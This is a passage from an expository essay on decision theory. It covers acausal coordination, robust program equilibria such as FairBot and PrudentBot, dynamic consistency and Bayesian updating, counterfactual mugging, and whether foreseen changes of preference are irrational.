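Such values are hard to specify. Nesov set two requirements. First, agents must be able to apply the same values in wholly unrelated situations, including worlds with other physical laws, even when they do not know the laws of their own world. Second, the values must still cover all the other situations, so that each agent has a reason to coordinate with agents elsewhere. "More dollars for me" fails both requirements, since it means little in a world without money and does not cover anyone else's situation. Nesov thought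 each requirement fairly easy to meet alone but did not know how to meet them together, and he admitted he was utterly confused about the problem.

Dai also questioned Nesov's claim that we already know cooperation is possible far more generally than among identical agents. He said that it might be, but that he did not see how anyone knew this, and asked for an explanation.

### Three parties and a digit of pi

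In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Nesov later gave an example of the kind of cooperation he had in mind. Agent O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, a hypothetical agent E knows that it is even, and agent U does not know which it is.

The digit is odd, so E "knows" something that is false in every possible world. O therefore seems to have no direct reason to take E into account, but E's position matters to O through U. O has a reason to consider U, whose ignorance involves no impossibility. U cannot rule E out, so U has to consider what E would want as well as what O would want.

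Suppose that under a proposed agreement, O would lose 1 unit of something that all three value and E would gain 3. Judging by what it knows, O sees a loss of 1. If U thinks odd and even equally likely, it values the agreement at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 and wants O to accept. O can rely on U's understanding of E, which Nesov says is much like U's understanding of O, instead of imagining from scratch an agent for whom arithmetic came out differently.

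This gives E's position a meaning for O, but does not yet give O a reason to accept the agreement. If U is only O's own earlier state of ignorance, O must decide whether to act on a ranking made with less knowledge, which is the question that divided the agents in the mugging. If U is a separate agent that exists alongside O and has not computed the digit, O may have a further reason to accept, because U might cooperate with O only if O honours agreements of this kind. That reason depends on whether U can tell what O will do.

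Nesov concluded more broadly from the example that an agent should think of hypothetical agents as negotiating many contracts of smaller scope, rather than insist on "a single global policy of mysterious origin". Each contract influences only the agents that subscribe to it, and each agent decides how to act by combining the contracts that apply to it. The parties may have different priors, may have worked out different mathematical facts and may even want different things. This proposal therefore has to work under harder conditions than his earlier one, which assumed that the instances shared values.

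A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* suggests that such a contract could be a computation that all the signatories allow to influence their actions. An agent chooses which contract to sign according to its values, but usually without knowing exactly what the contract will require, since that can depend on who else signs. Like the multiplication on Earth and Mars, the contract can run in many places and give matching instructions in each. It can also be much smaller than the agents that consult it, and those agents need not be otherwise alike.

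### Programs that read each other's code

The best evidence that agents that differ from each other can cooperate comes from research on *program games*. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an act. The programs form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

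The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program. But CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically but is written differently. It works only between copies, a weakness Nesov also saw in UDT's form of coordination.

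*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that can cooperate with programs that are not copies of itself. FairBot searches for a proof, from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

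It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. The argument that they cooperate runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate itself.
2. This reasoning uses only the definitions of the two programs, so the axioms themselves prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
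3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever such axioms prove a conditional of this form, they also prove the statement itself.
4. S therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument still works if the programs are written in different programming languages or even, within limits, use different axioms. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

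FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program could do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that computable programs with limited resources can cooperate in a similar way. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), two copies of a FairBot that reads only proofs up to a certain length cooperate once that limit is large enough, but how large it must be is still an open problem.

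Another FairBot design simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so this version cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the other program does in the simulation. With ε = 0.05, a chain of such programs simulating one another ends after 20 runs on average. ε can't be too high, because an unconditional defector gains whenever FairBot cooperates outright. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting alone, the defector gets 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε is above two thirds.

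*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) contains the result closest to Nesov's claim. It considers four programs: FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot, the simulating version, and one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. With suitable settings, every pairing of the four cooperates and is an equilibrium. The programs were developed in different ways and use different reasoning, so cooperation does not depend on a shared decision procedure. Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves still defect against all four.

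Dai asked how we know that cooperation is possible so generally. There is now a proof for programs like these, but people designed them to reward cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the same game, since a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect. Barasz and colleagues also point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent could punish any feature of its code.

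In larger groups, a program may simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs a common sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. Without that sequence, simulating programs can still cooperate in some games with several players, but they cannot reach every outcome available to programs that compare code.

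### Worlds that cannot inspect each other

All these programs receive each other's code before they act. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setting. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that the outcomes of single games remain counterintuitive even when each side can see all of the other's procedures.

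Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examined what happens when programs have less information about their opponents. In their model, a program receives probabilities about which program it faces, which may or may not identify the opponent. If the probabilities are the same whatever program the opponent submits, the program has nothing to respond to and in effect picks an act in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to defection again. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

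Programs can coordinate if they are identical or if they can inspect each other. Unrelated agents in separate worlds meet neither condition. Counterfactual mugging avoids this problem by assuming that Omega can predict the agent and that the agent knows this.

The program results therefore help Nesov most with coordination between instances of a single agent. Suppose two instances share the same code, but one has an hour to think and the other has a second. The first knows its own code, so it can work out what the second would do. The second cannot run the first's hour-long computation, but it might find a short proof about the result. Neither needs to receive anything from the other's world.

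Strangers know much less about each other. According to *Acausal trade*, an agent might guess the source code of another agent it never meets, or know that the two have similar mental architectures. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* acknowledges that the less alike two agents are, the weaker the relationship between their decisions. A sceptic commenting on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argued that such partners know only what they can deduce about each other from a general model of the universe. There are then far too many possible partners to model, and some would reward the same conduct that others would punish. The No-mega case raised the same worry about the mugging.

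Shared values would remove the temptation to defect, which FairBot and its relatives were built to overcome, but the agents would still need a way to choose among equally good combinations. Barasz and colleagues list games with more than one cooperative solution among their open problems, and the two copies in Dai's game face this choice even though their interests coincide. A contract that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2 would win them the money, and so would the reverse assignment. But if each copy adopts the contract that gives it A, both take A and get nothing.

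## What dynamic consistency requires of utilities

Nesov wanted the instances of an agent to share fixed values while their decision procedures differed. In ordinary decisions, an agent that keeps its utilities and updates on what it observes will always carry out its own best plan. Constant utilities are not strictly necessary for this, because some changes of utility would leave the plan intact. In the counterfactual mugging, however, an agent with fixed utilities breaks its plan because it updates.

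### A formal definition

Let π be the policy an agent has adopted, o an observation it might make, and a and b two acts open to it after o. Write π[o→a] for the policy that prescribes a after o and agrees with π everywhere else. The agent is dynamically consistent if, for every such o, a and b,

a ≽ b after o, if and only if π[o→a] ≽ π[o→b] before any observation

where ≽ means "ranks at least as high as". The later ranking of acts must match the prior's ranking of policies that differ only in that act.

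For the commuter, the policies "take the umbrella only after a forecast of rain" and "never take it" differ only in what she does after a forecast of rain. Under her prior, the first has an expected utility of −1.8 and the second −4. To be dynamically consistent, she must therefore prefer taking the umbrella once she hears that forecast.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, require only that the option an agent planned to take still be optimal when the time comes. They argue that a reversal matters only if it affects something the agent would have chosen, so the ranking of the other options can change. The difference between this and a stricter requirement hardly matters when there are only two acts, as in the mugging.

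### Why updating usually keeps an agent to its plans

Let a *state* be everything about a possible world except what the agent does in it. In an ordinary decision problem, the state alone determines what the agent observes. What happens in a state depends only on the act the agent performs there, and not on what it would have done after some other observation. Let p(s) be the prior probability of state s, o(s) the observation the agent makes in s, and u(s, a) the utility of performing a in s. A policy then has the value

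EU(π) = Σ p(s) × u(s, π(o(s)))

Now compare two policies that differ only after o. Any state in which the agent observes something else adds the same amount to both values, so those terms cancel. This leaves

EU(π[o→a]) − EU(π[o→b]) = Σ p(s) × [u(s, a) − u(s, b)]

where the sum runs only over the states in which the agent observes o.

An agent who updates on o drops the other states and divides the remaining probabilities by P(o), the total prior probability of observing o. If its utilities have not changed, the difference it now finds between the two acts is the same sum divided by P(o):

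EU(a given o) − EU(b given o) = [EU(π[o→a]) − EU(π[o→b])] / P(o)

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so the agent prefers a to b after o exactly when, under its prior, it preferred the policy containing a. Fixed utilities with updating are therefore sufficient for dynamic consistency in problems of this kind.

The commuter's figures fit the formula. Her two policies differ by 2.2 under the prior. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella scores −2 and leaving it scores −7.5. The difference of 5.5 equals 2.2 divided by the 0.4 probability of that forecast. Siniscalchi (2011) likewise states the general result that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency if the agent's attitudes to risk do not change.

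### Changing one's mind about an act

When the commuter leaves her umbrella at home after a dry forecast, she follows her policy and her utilities stay the same.

Suppose instead that she hears a forecast of rain but, on her way to the door, starts to find the umbrella so embarrassing that carrying it now scores −8. Leaving it still scores −7.5, so she leaves it, although her policy was to take it. Her utility for a complete outcome has changed. She values a day spent dry under an umbrella less than she did when she made the plan, and no fact about the weather explains the change.

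One can tell the two cases apart by describing an outcome in full, including the weather and what she carried, and asking whether she would still give it the same score. Her behaviour is a poor guide, because her values might change without ever affecting her choice to pack the umbrella every day, whatever the forecast, and they might stay the same even if her behaviour varied daily.

### When choices are also evidence

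The derivation assumed that the agent's policy has no effect on what it observes. Without this assumption, a CDT agent can be inconsistent even if its utilities are fixed and it updates correctly. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses an example in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

In Ahmed's "Newcomb Insurance", the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on the predictor. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs, in dollars, are these:

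| Plan | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

A CDT agent that could settle its whole plan in advance would not choose one that included betting "right". Whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking two and betting "wrong", and taking two boxes and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". But after the agent has taken its boxes, it is almost certain that the predictor foresaw its choice, so it bets "right". The agent values money the same way throughout, and its only new evidence when it bets is its own first choice, which depends on its policy.

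Schwarz does not count this against CDT. The table treats both choices as under the agent's control at once, but the agent must choose its boxes before it can place the bet and cannot change them afterwards. On his view, the table ranks plans that the agent is never able to choose as a whole, so that ranking need not match the ranking of individual acts. An EDT agent avoids the conflict in this example. If the predictor is almost never wrong, taking one box and betting "right" is worth about $125, more than any other plan, and EDT recommends the same bet when the time comes.

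### Theorems that start from fixed utilities

Most published theorems on dynamic consistency hold the utility function constant and ask how the probabilities must change. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a short proof that only Bayesian updating will do:

1. Consider plans that differ only in what the agent does after one signal. Before the signal arrives, the agent ranks these plans by expected utility, using the prior probabilities conditional on that signal, because everything else cancels.
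2. After the signal, the agent ranks the corresponding acts by expected utility, using whatever probabilities it then holds.
3. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings the same.
4. If the utility function is the same in both, and there are enough acts to compare, only one set of probabilities can produce that ranking. The later probabilities must therefore equal the conditional ones.

The proof depends on a wide choice of acts. Suppose the commuter hears a forecast of rain and raises her probability of rain only to 0.5, when it should be 0.75. If carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 2, she still takes it, so this choice does not reveal the error. If carrying it lowers her utility by 6, her prior favours taking it after a forecast of rain, because the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the expected loss is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. But once she hears the forecast, she expects a benefit of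 only 5, so she leaves it at home. To choose consistently for every possible loss from carrying the umbrella, an agent must assign rain a probability of exactly 0.75 after the forecast.

Several earlier results support the same conclusion. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about conditional choice. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that Bayes' rule is the only consistent updating rule for an expected-utility agent whose later preferences do not depend on which options it had to choose from. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, used weaker assumptions than expected utility. They dropped the principle that a comparison between two acts should depend only on the states in which they differ, and still found that a consistent agent must behave as though it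 had probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule.

These theorems do not restrict an agent's beliefs after an event it had assigned probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this gap a major drawback of the standard model. The gap arises because, in the derivation above, policies that differ only after o have the same value if P(o) is zero, so the prior gives the agent no guidance about what to do after o.

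Consistency does not require the prior to be accurate either. Suppose the radio's record supports the commuter's original figures, but she suspects that the station tosses a coin half the time. Noor and Yang model this kind of distrust by mixing the stated reliability of a signal with another that the agent fears may be the true one. With this mixture, she puts the chance of a rain forecast at 0.625 on a wet day and one third on a dry day. A forecast of rain then raises her probability of rain from 0.4 to about 0.56 instead of 0.75. She will still carry out her plans if they allowed for the same suspicion, even though she seems to be updating badly to anyone who trusts the radio.

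The theorems cannot show that a consistent agent must keep its utilities, because they assume that it does.

### A change of utility that leaves every choice alone

Two agents can disagree about the coin's probabilities and the value of money yet rank all policies the same way, because only the product of probability and utility matters. Within one agent, a change in probabilities over time can likewise be offset by a change in utilities.

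A farmer thinks a dry summer and a wet summer are equally likely. Sorghum is worth 6 to him in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one, while rice is worth nothing in a dry summer and 8 in a wet one. A week later, having learned nothing about the weather, he values everything that happens in a dry summer twice as much as before. He also now gives the dry summer a probability of 1/3 and the wet one 2/3.

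| | Value of sorghum | Value of rice |
|---|---|---|
| At first | ½ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| After both changes | ⅓ × 12 = 4 | ⅔ × 8 = 5⅓ |
| If only the utilities had changed | ½ × 12 = 6 | ½ × 8 = 4 |

Together, the two changes multiply the value of every crop by 4/3, since ⅓ × 2x + ⅔ × y equals 4/3 × (½x + ½y) whatever x and y are. The farmer will therefore carry out any plan he made the week before, even though his utility function is different. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the general point that, when there are two states, one can attribute any probability strictly between 0 and 1 to an agent and still fit the same preferences by rescaling the utility function.

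One can reply that the farmer has not really changed. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) describes a school of decision theorists who treat probabilities and utilities simply as numbers that together reproduce an agent's preferences. On their view, the supposed change of utility is a relabelling, because the two sets of numbers describe the same man, much as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

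Others think beliefs are more than this. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can give the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) proposes a way to identify an agent's "actual" utility function, which stays the same when new information changes the agent's beliefs. If the farmer's beliefs are real in this sense, he has lowered his probability of a dry summer from 1/2 to 1/3 without evidence, so his new belief is a mistake. He still follows his plans only because his new belief and new values happen to offset each other.

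Doubling his dry-summer utilities can make the farmer inconsistent even if evidence justifies his new beliefs. Suppose a reliable forecast leads him to assign 1/3 to a dry summer and 2/3 to a wet one, and he can also plant a third crop worth 9 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. His plan for that forecast would be to grow rice, since its expected utility is 5⅓ and the third crop's is ⅓ × 9 = 3. After he doubles his dry-summer utilities, the third crop's expected utility is 6, so he plants it and breaks his plan. To be consistent, his later choice must match the plan he made for that forecast, not what he would have done without a forecast.

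An agent that updates correctly therefore has little room to change its utilities. In the states that remain possible, it must keep the same relative differences between acts. It can double all its utilities, which only changes their scale, and it can add a different constant to the utilities in each state. The farmer might come to regard dry summers as worse by 100 whatever he plants, perhaps because he has grown fond of a river that dries up. This lowers the expected value of every crop by 50 and affects none of his choices. He has no mistaken belief, and on a realist view his values have truly changed. So even for an agent with correct beliefs, dynamic consistency requires utilities to stay constant only where a change would affect what the agent does.

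Utilities in states that an observation has ruled out can change too. After hearing a forecast of rain, the commuter could stop caring how her day would have gone had the forecast been dry, and she would still carry out her plan. In the mugging, however, whether the agent carries out its plan depends on its attitude to the ruled-out state.

### Three properties that conflict in the mugging

In the mugging, what the agent does after tails also determines what it receives after heads, so the heads terms no longer cancel when one compares the policies of paying and refusing. Under the prior, paying is better by 4,950 in expectation, but an agent who updates on tails drops the heads terms and finds paying worse by 100.

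An agent in this position therefore cannot update on tails, keep its original utilities, and be dynamically consistent all at once. If it updates and keeps its utilities, it prefers to refuse, but consistency requires it to prefer paying. The argument relies on the agent being certain it is real and on its original utilities depending only on the money it receives in the world it is in.

An agent can have any two of the properties:

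| Agent | Updates on tails? | Keeps its utilities? | Dynamically consistent? | Value of paying after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | No | Yes | Yes | 4,950 |
| Ordinary updater | Yes | Yes | No | −100 |
| Updater that comes to value the other branch | Yes | No | Yes | 9,900 |

The last of these agents assigns probability 1 to the coin having landed tails. To prefer paying, it must now value the money its policy would have brought if the coin had landed heads. If it counts that money in full, paying is worth −100 + 10,000 = 9,900 and refusing is worth 0. The 9,900 is the prior expected value of paying, 4,950, divided by the 0.5 probability of tails. Updating produces the same rescaling in ordinary problems.

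A fair coin makes it hard to see how much this agent has to put into its values, because both branches get equal weight. Suppose the coin had a 0.8 chance of landing tails. The prior value of paying would be 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 10,000 = 1,920. Dividing by 0.8 gives 2,400, and to reach this figure after tails, the agent must count each dollar in the heads branch as a quarter of a dollar in its own. That quarter is the ratio of the prior probabilities, 0.2 to 0.8. After seeing tails, the agent's beliefs no longer include the heads branch, so its values must give that branch the same relative weight its prior did. With a different weight, the agent might still pay $100 for a chance at $10,000, but it would break its plan for some other price and prize.

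If the prior represented beliefs, the agent now cares about money that it knows nobody will receive. If the prior was a caring measure, the new utilities restore a concern that updating had removed. Either way, the agent's choices after tails match those of a UDT agent.

### Valuing the other branch from the start

An agent could avoid the conflict if its utilities covered both branches before the coin was tossed. Perea (2026), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, points out that a player may care about what people would have done as well as what they did. Similarly, an agent might, in every world, add what it receives there to what it would have received had the coin landed the other way. If its policy is to pay, its total is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 after heads and −100 + 10,000 = 9,900 after tails. It can then update on tails and pay without changing its utilities.

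This agent's preferences differ from those of the agent in Nesov's puzzle. If both are offered a bet that wins $150 with probability 0.2 and loses $100 with probability 0.8, the agent in Nesov's puzzle, which cares about its own money, expects to lose $50 on average and declines. This agent adds up the branches, so it scores the bet at 150 − 100 = 50 whichever way it turns out and accepts. In every world, it would have to weight each branch by its prior probability to bet sensibly. It would then give a policy the same score in every world, so updating could never affect its choices.

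If an agent's values cover counterfactual worlds from the start, as Nesov requires, the agent keeps its utilities constant and can update as often as it likes. This is possible only because its utilities already contain the prior that UDT keeps separately.

### Why the theorems do not settle the mugging

The theorems prove that an agent with fixed utilities is consistent only if it updates, yet in the mugging such an agent is consistent only if it does not. These results are compatible because Noor and Yang define consistency by comparing plans that differ only in what happens after the observed signal, and the mugging has no two such plans. Changing the response to tails from "refuse" to "pay" also changes the outcome after heads from nothing to $10,000.

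Hanany and Klibanoff impose the same restriction and defend it with an example. Someone divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. When one of the events occurs, she would have done better to bet everything on it. They argue that it would be absurd to call her inconsistent because her original allocation no longer looks best, so they compare only acts with the same consequences wherever the observed event does not occur. An agent that updates on tails and refuses to pay does not violate their axiom, but it is inconsistent under the definition at the start of this section, which compares policies by the acts they prescribe.

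Hanany and Klibanoff's example gives little reason to excuse the refusal. The gambler has already placed her bets when the event occurs, so she can no longer move the money. When the agent hears Omega's request, it can still carry out or abandon the plan it would have chosen. Hanany and Klibanoff describe the idea behind their axiom as respect for optimal plans when a planned-for contingency arises. An agent that refuses does not respect its optimal plan, even though the formal axiom does not cover its case. The theorems therefore support updating in problems where the branches do not interact, but neither support nor refute it in the mugging.

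In the mugging, a consistent agent must give up what economists call *consequentialism*, which Galanis defines as the requirement that later preferences not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not occur. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies both this requirement and dynamic consistency in ordinary problems, but it cannot satisfy both in the mugging, because the only reason to pay is a forgone $10,000.

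Decision theorists have also given up consequentialism for some agents that do not maximise expected utility. What these agents want in one branch can depend on what would have happened in another. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, argues that such an agent can stay consistent only if its later preferences take into account the decisions it would have made in those other branches, as well as their outcomes. Hanany and Klibanoff also give up consequentialism, for agents who judge each act by the least favourable of several priors. These agents still use Bayes' rule, but the priors they update can depend on the plan they chose and the options they had.

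## Whether a foreseen change of preference is irrational

The theorems on updating take a constant utility function for granted. The usual case for keeping one constant is practical: an agent that knows its values will change also knows that it will end up working against itself. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences foresees that it will act against its present aims.
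2. Other people can exploit this conflict, or the agent will waste resources on it.
3. A rational agent avoids exploitation and waste.
4. So a rational agent's preferences do not change.

The classic examples behind the first premise come from economics, and the economist who gave the earliest of them did not accept the conclusion.

### Discounting the future

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period. She chooses the plan that maximises

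∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

where τ is the present date, C(t) is her consumption at date t, u is how good that consumption is when it comes, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That affects u and stays the same all year. He might also care more about it as the day comes closer, which affects λ.

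He asked whether the consumer will still want to follow her plan later if everything turns out as she expected. In general she will not. Her later preferences are certain to agree with her plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning she discounts the future at a constant rate. Then all the remaining dates gain weight in the same proportion as time passes, so their relative weights do not change.

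*Hyperbolic* discounting, the impatience behind the alarm that people set in the evening and switch off in the morning, instead gives a reward t days away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). This weight falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. Suppose someone can have $60 on day 10 or $100 on day 12:

| Weight on a reward t days away | $60 and $100, judged on day 0 | $60 and $100, judged on day 10 |
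|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + t) | 5.5 and 7.7 | 60 and 33.3 |
| 0.8ᵗ | 6.4 and 6.9 | 60 and 64 |
| 0.7ᵗ | 1.7 and 1.4 | 60 and 49 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $100 but then takes the $60. The people in the other two rows disagree about waiting, but neither changes their mind. The hyperbolic discounter's utility function has changed, because "takes $60 on day 10" describes the same complete outcome on both dates but ranks differently against the alternative.

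Strotz saw this pattern in everyday resolutions to start saving next month, and in the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. He described two sensible responses. One is *precommitment*, in which people give something up to remove their own future options. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant losing interest. The other is *consistent planning*, in which a person chooses the best plan among those she would actually carry out.

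He accepted the first premise but found nothing "patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time. He thought rationality required only that people take the conflict into account. He even thought it irrational to stick to an old plan merely because it had once been the best.

### Three ways to face a change

Peter Hammond's example of the potential addict, from 1976, makes the options easy to compare. A man is wondering whether to try a drug. He would most like to try it once and stop, and he would much rather never try it than become addicted. But he knows that if he tries it, he will want to carry on. Suppose his values are these:

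| Outcome | Value before the first dose | Value after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries it and stops | 5 | 5 |
| Never tries it | 0 | 0 |
| Tries it and carries on | −50 | 8 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan he now likes best and assumes he will follow it. He tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A *sophisticated* chooser, Strotz's consistent planner, first predicts what he would do after a dose. He sees that trying the drug leads to −50, so he never tries it. Edward McClennen defended a third possibility, *resolute* choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan, which is to try the drug once and stop, and carries it out because he adopted it, even if he would choose differently were he starting afresh.

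The resolute man ends up with 5 and the sophisticated man with 0, and 5 is better by either column. But after the first dose, the resolute man has to pass up an outcome that he now values at 8. He no longer ranks his plan first, because his values for complete outcomes have changed, whereas a UDT agent that pays Omega still ranks its policy first. The resolute man therefore needs a reason to defer to a ranking he has given up, and Strotz thought there was none. A defender of resolute choice can reply that he could not have got the 5 any other way.

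### What foresight prevents

The second premise usually rests on a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the trader worse off. For example, on Monday a collector prefers picture A to picture B by $10. On Tuesday she will prefer B to A by $10, and she will keep whichever picture she holds on Tuesday night. She owns B, and a dealer charges $1 for each swap.

If she is naive, she pays $1 for A on Monday and $1 to get B back on Tuesday. She then has the picture she started with and is $2 poorer. If she foresees Tuesday's swap, she refuses Monday's, because she would keep A only until Tuesday. She would still pay up to $10 on Monday for A together with a contract that stops her from swapping back, because on Monday she values A at $10 more than B.

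| Collector | Result | Gain over keeping B, by Monday's values | Gain over keeping B, by Tuesday's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | B, $2 poorer | −2 | −2 |
| Sophisticated | B | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding contract at $7 | A, $7 poorer | 3 | −17 |
| Resolute | A, $1 poorer | 9 | −11 |

Only the naive collector ends up worse off by both sets of values. On Monday she mistakenly believed that she would still want A on Tuesday, despite good evidence that she would not. An agent can correct that mistake without changing what it wants on either day. Foresight therefore stops the exploitation, though the two days' preferences still conflict. Unlike the resolute man with the drug, the resolute collector gains nothing by her later values, so it is harder to persuade her on Tuesday to keep to the plan.

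The premise also mentions waste, and foresight does not remove all of it. On both days the collector would rather have A for $1 than for $7, and with steady preferences she would not have needed the contract. She also has to make sure that the contract holds. She would break it on Tuesday if she could do so for $6, so on Monday she should pay only for a contract that costs more than $10 to break.

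But an avoidable cost is not always a sign of irrationality. Buying a lock may be sensible even though the householder would have kept her money in a town without burglars. Keeping one's preferences fixed can be expensive too. If the collector could prevent Tuesday's change only by spending $50 on hypnosis, she would do better to let it happen. Strotz also observed that people who are unsure of their future tastes will pay to keep their options open. The third premise is plausible if it means that a rational agent does not accept losses it could cheaply avoid, but then it supports planning for a change at least as well as it supports never changing.

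### Arntzenius's principle

Perhaps there is something wrong with a foreseen reversal even if nobody can profit from it. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposed that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He called his formal version *Desire Reflection*:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Here Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to her at the earlier time, all things considered, and the right-hand side is her expectation, at that time, of how desirable X will be to her later.

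The principle allows tastes to change. Someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange. If she cares about enjoying her lunch, she will already want the orange. Her utility for complete outcomes, which include what she likes when she eats, can then stay the same. This explanation does not apply to the collector, because on Monday she wants to own A on Tuesday night regardless of how she will feel about it then.

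The first of Arntzenius's two arguments is a money pump like the collector's, in which a customer pays to change his order from orange juice to coffee and then pays to change it back. Arntzenius concedes that a customer with foresight could refuse the first change. He still finds "something deeply worrying" about such reversals, and compares them to preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. His argument then rests on an intuition that Strotz evidently did not share.

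His second argument supports a narrower principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids only violations that arise merely because the person updates on evidence. Suppose a friend has the same initial beliefs and utilities as you, then learns something he is not allowed to tell you and can only advise you what to do. Arntzenius argues that you should surely take his advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

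This argument is persuasive in ordinary cases, but it depends on the friend wanting what you want. On Tuesday the collector wants a different picture, though she has learned nothing important since Monday. The argument therefore doesn't support the stronger principle, the one that would rule out changes of value.

It also runs into trouble in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose a friend sees how the coin landed and advises you on whether to pay. After tails he will tell you to refuse, so anyone who always takes his advice is following the policy that looked worse before the toss. Yet an agent that updates, and treats its choices as evidence about Omega's prediction, satisfies Desire Reflection even though it abandons its plan after tails. It values being a payer at −100 if it learns that the coin landed tails and at 10,000 if it learns heads. The average is 4,950, which equals its value before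 the toss, as the equation requires.

Arntzenius used the weak principle mainly against EDT. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box A holds $10 or nothing, box B holds $1, and the predictor of Mary's choice is right 90 per cent of the time. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Yet Mary knows that once she sees what is in A, whatever it is, she will value taking both at $1 more than taking A alone.

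Wolfgang Schwarz replied in *Desire Reflection* with a conditional principle: given that you will later value an act at x, you should value it at x now. He derives this from the corresponding principle for beliefs, assuming that you will respond rationally to new evidence. Mary satisfies Schwarz's version because, given that A holds $10, she already values taking it alone at $10. Her desire for money does not change. So even people who find foreseen reversals worrying disagree about which ones a principle should forbid, and some of the disputed reversals involve no change of values.

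### Rationality at a time

Brian Hedden denies that rationality requires any agreement between a person's attitudes at different times. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), he defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what it is rational for someone to do now depends on what she believes and wants now. On this view, she should treat her earlier and later attitudes as she would treat another person's. They can be evidence or obstacles, but they have no special authority over her.

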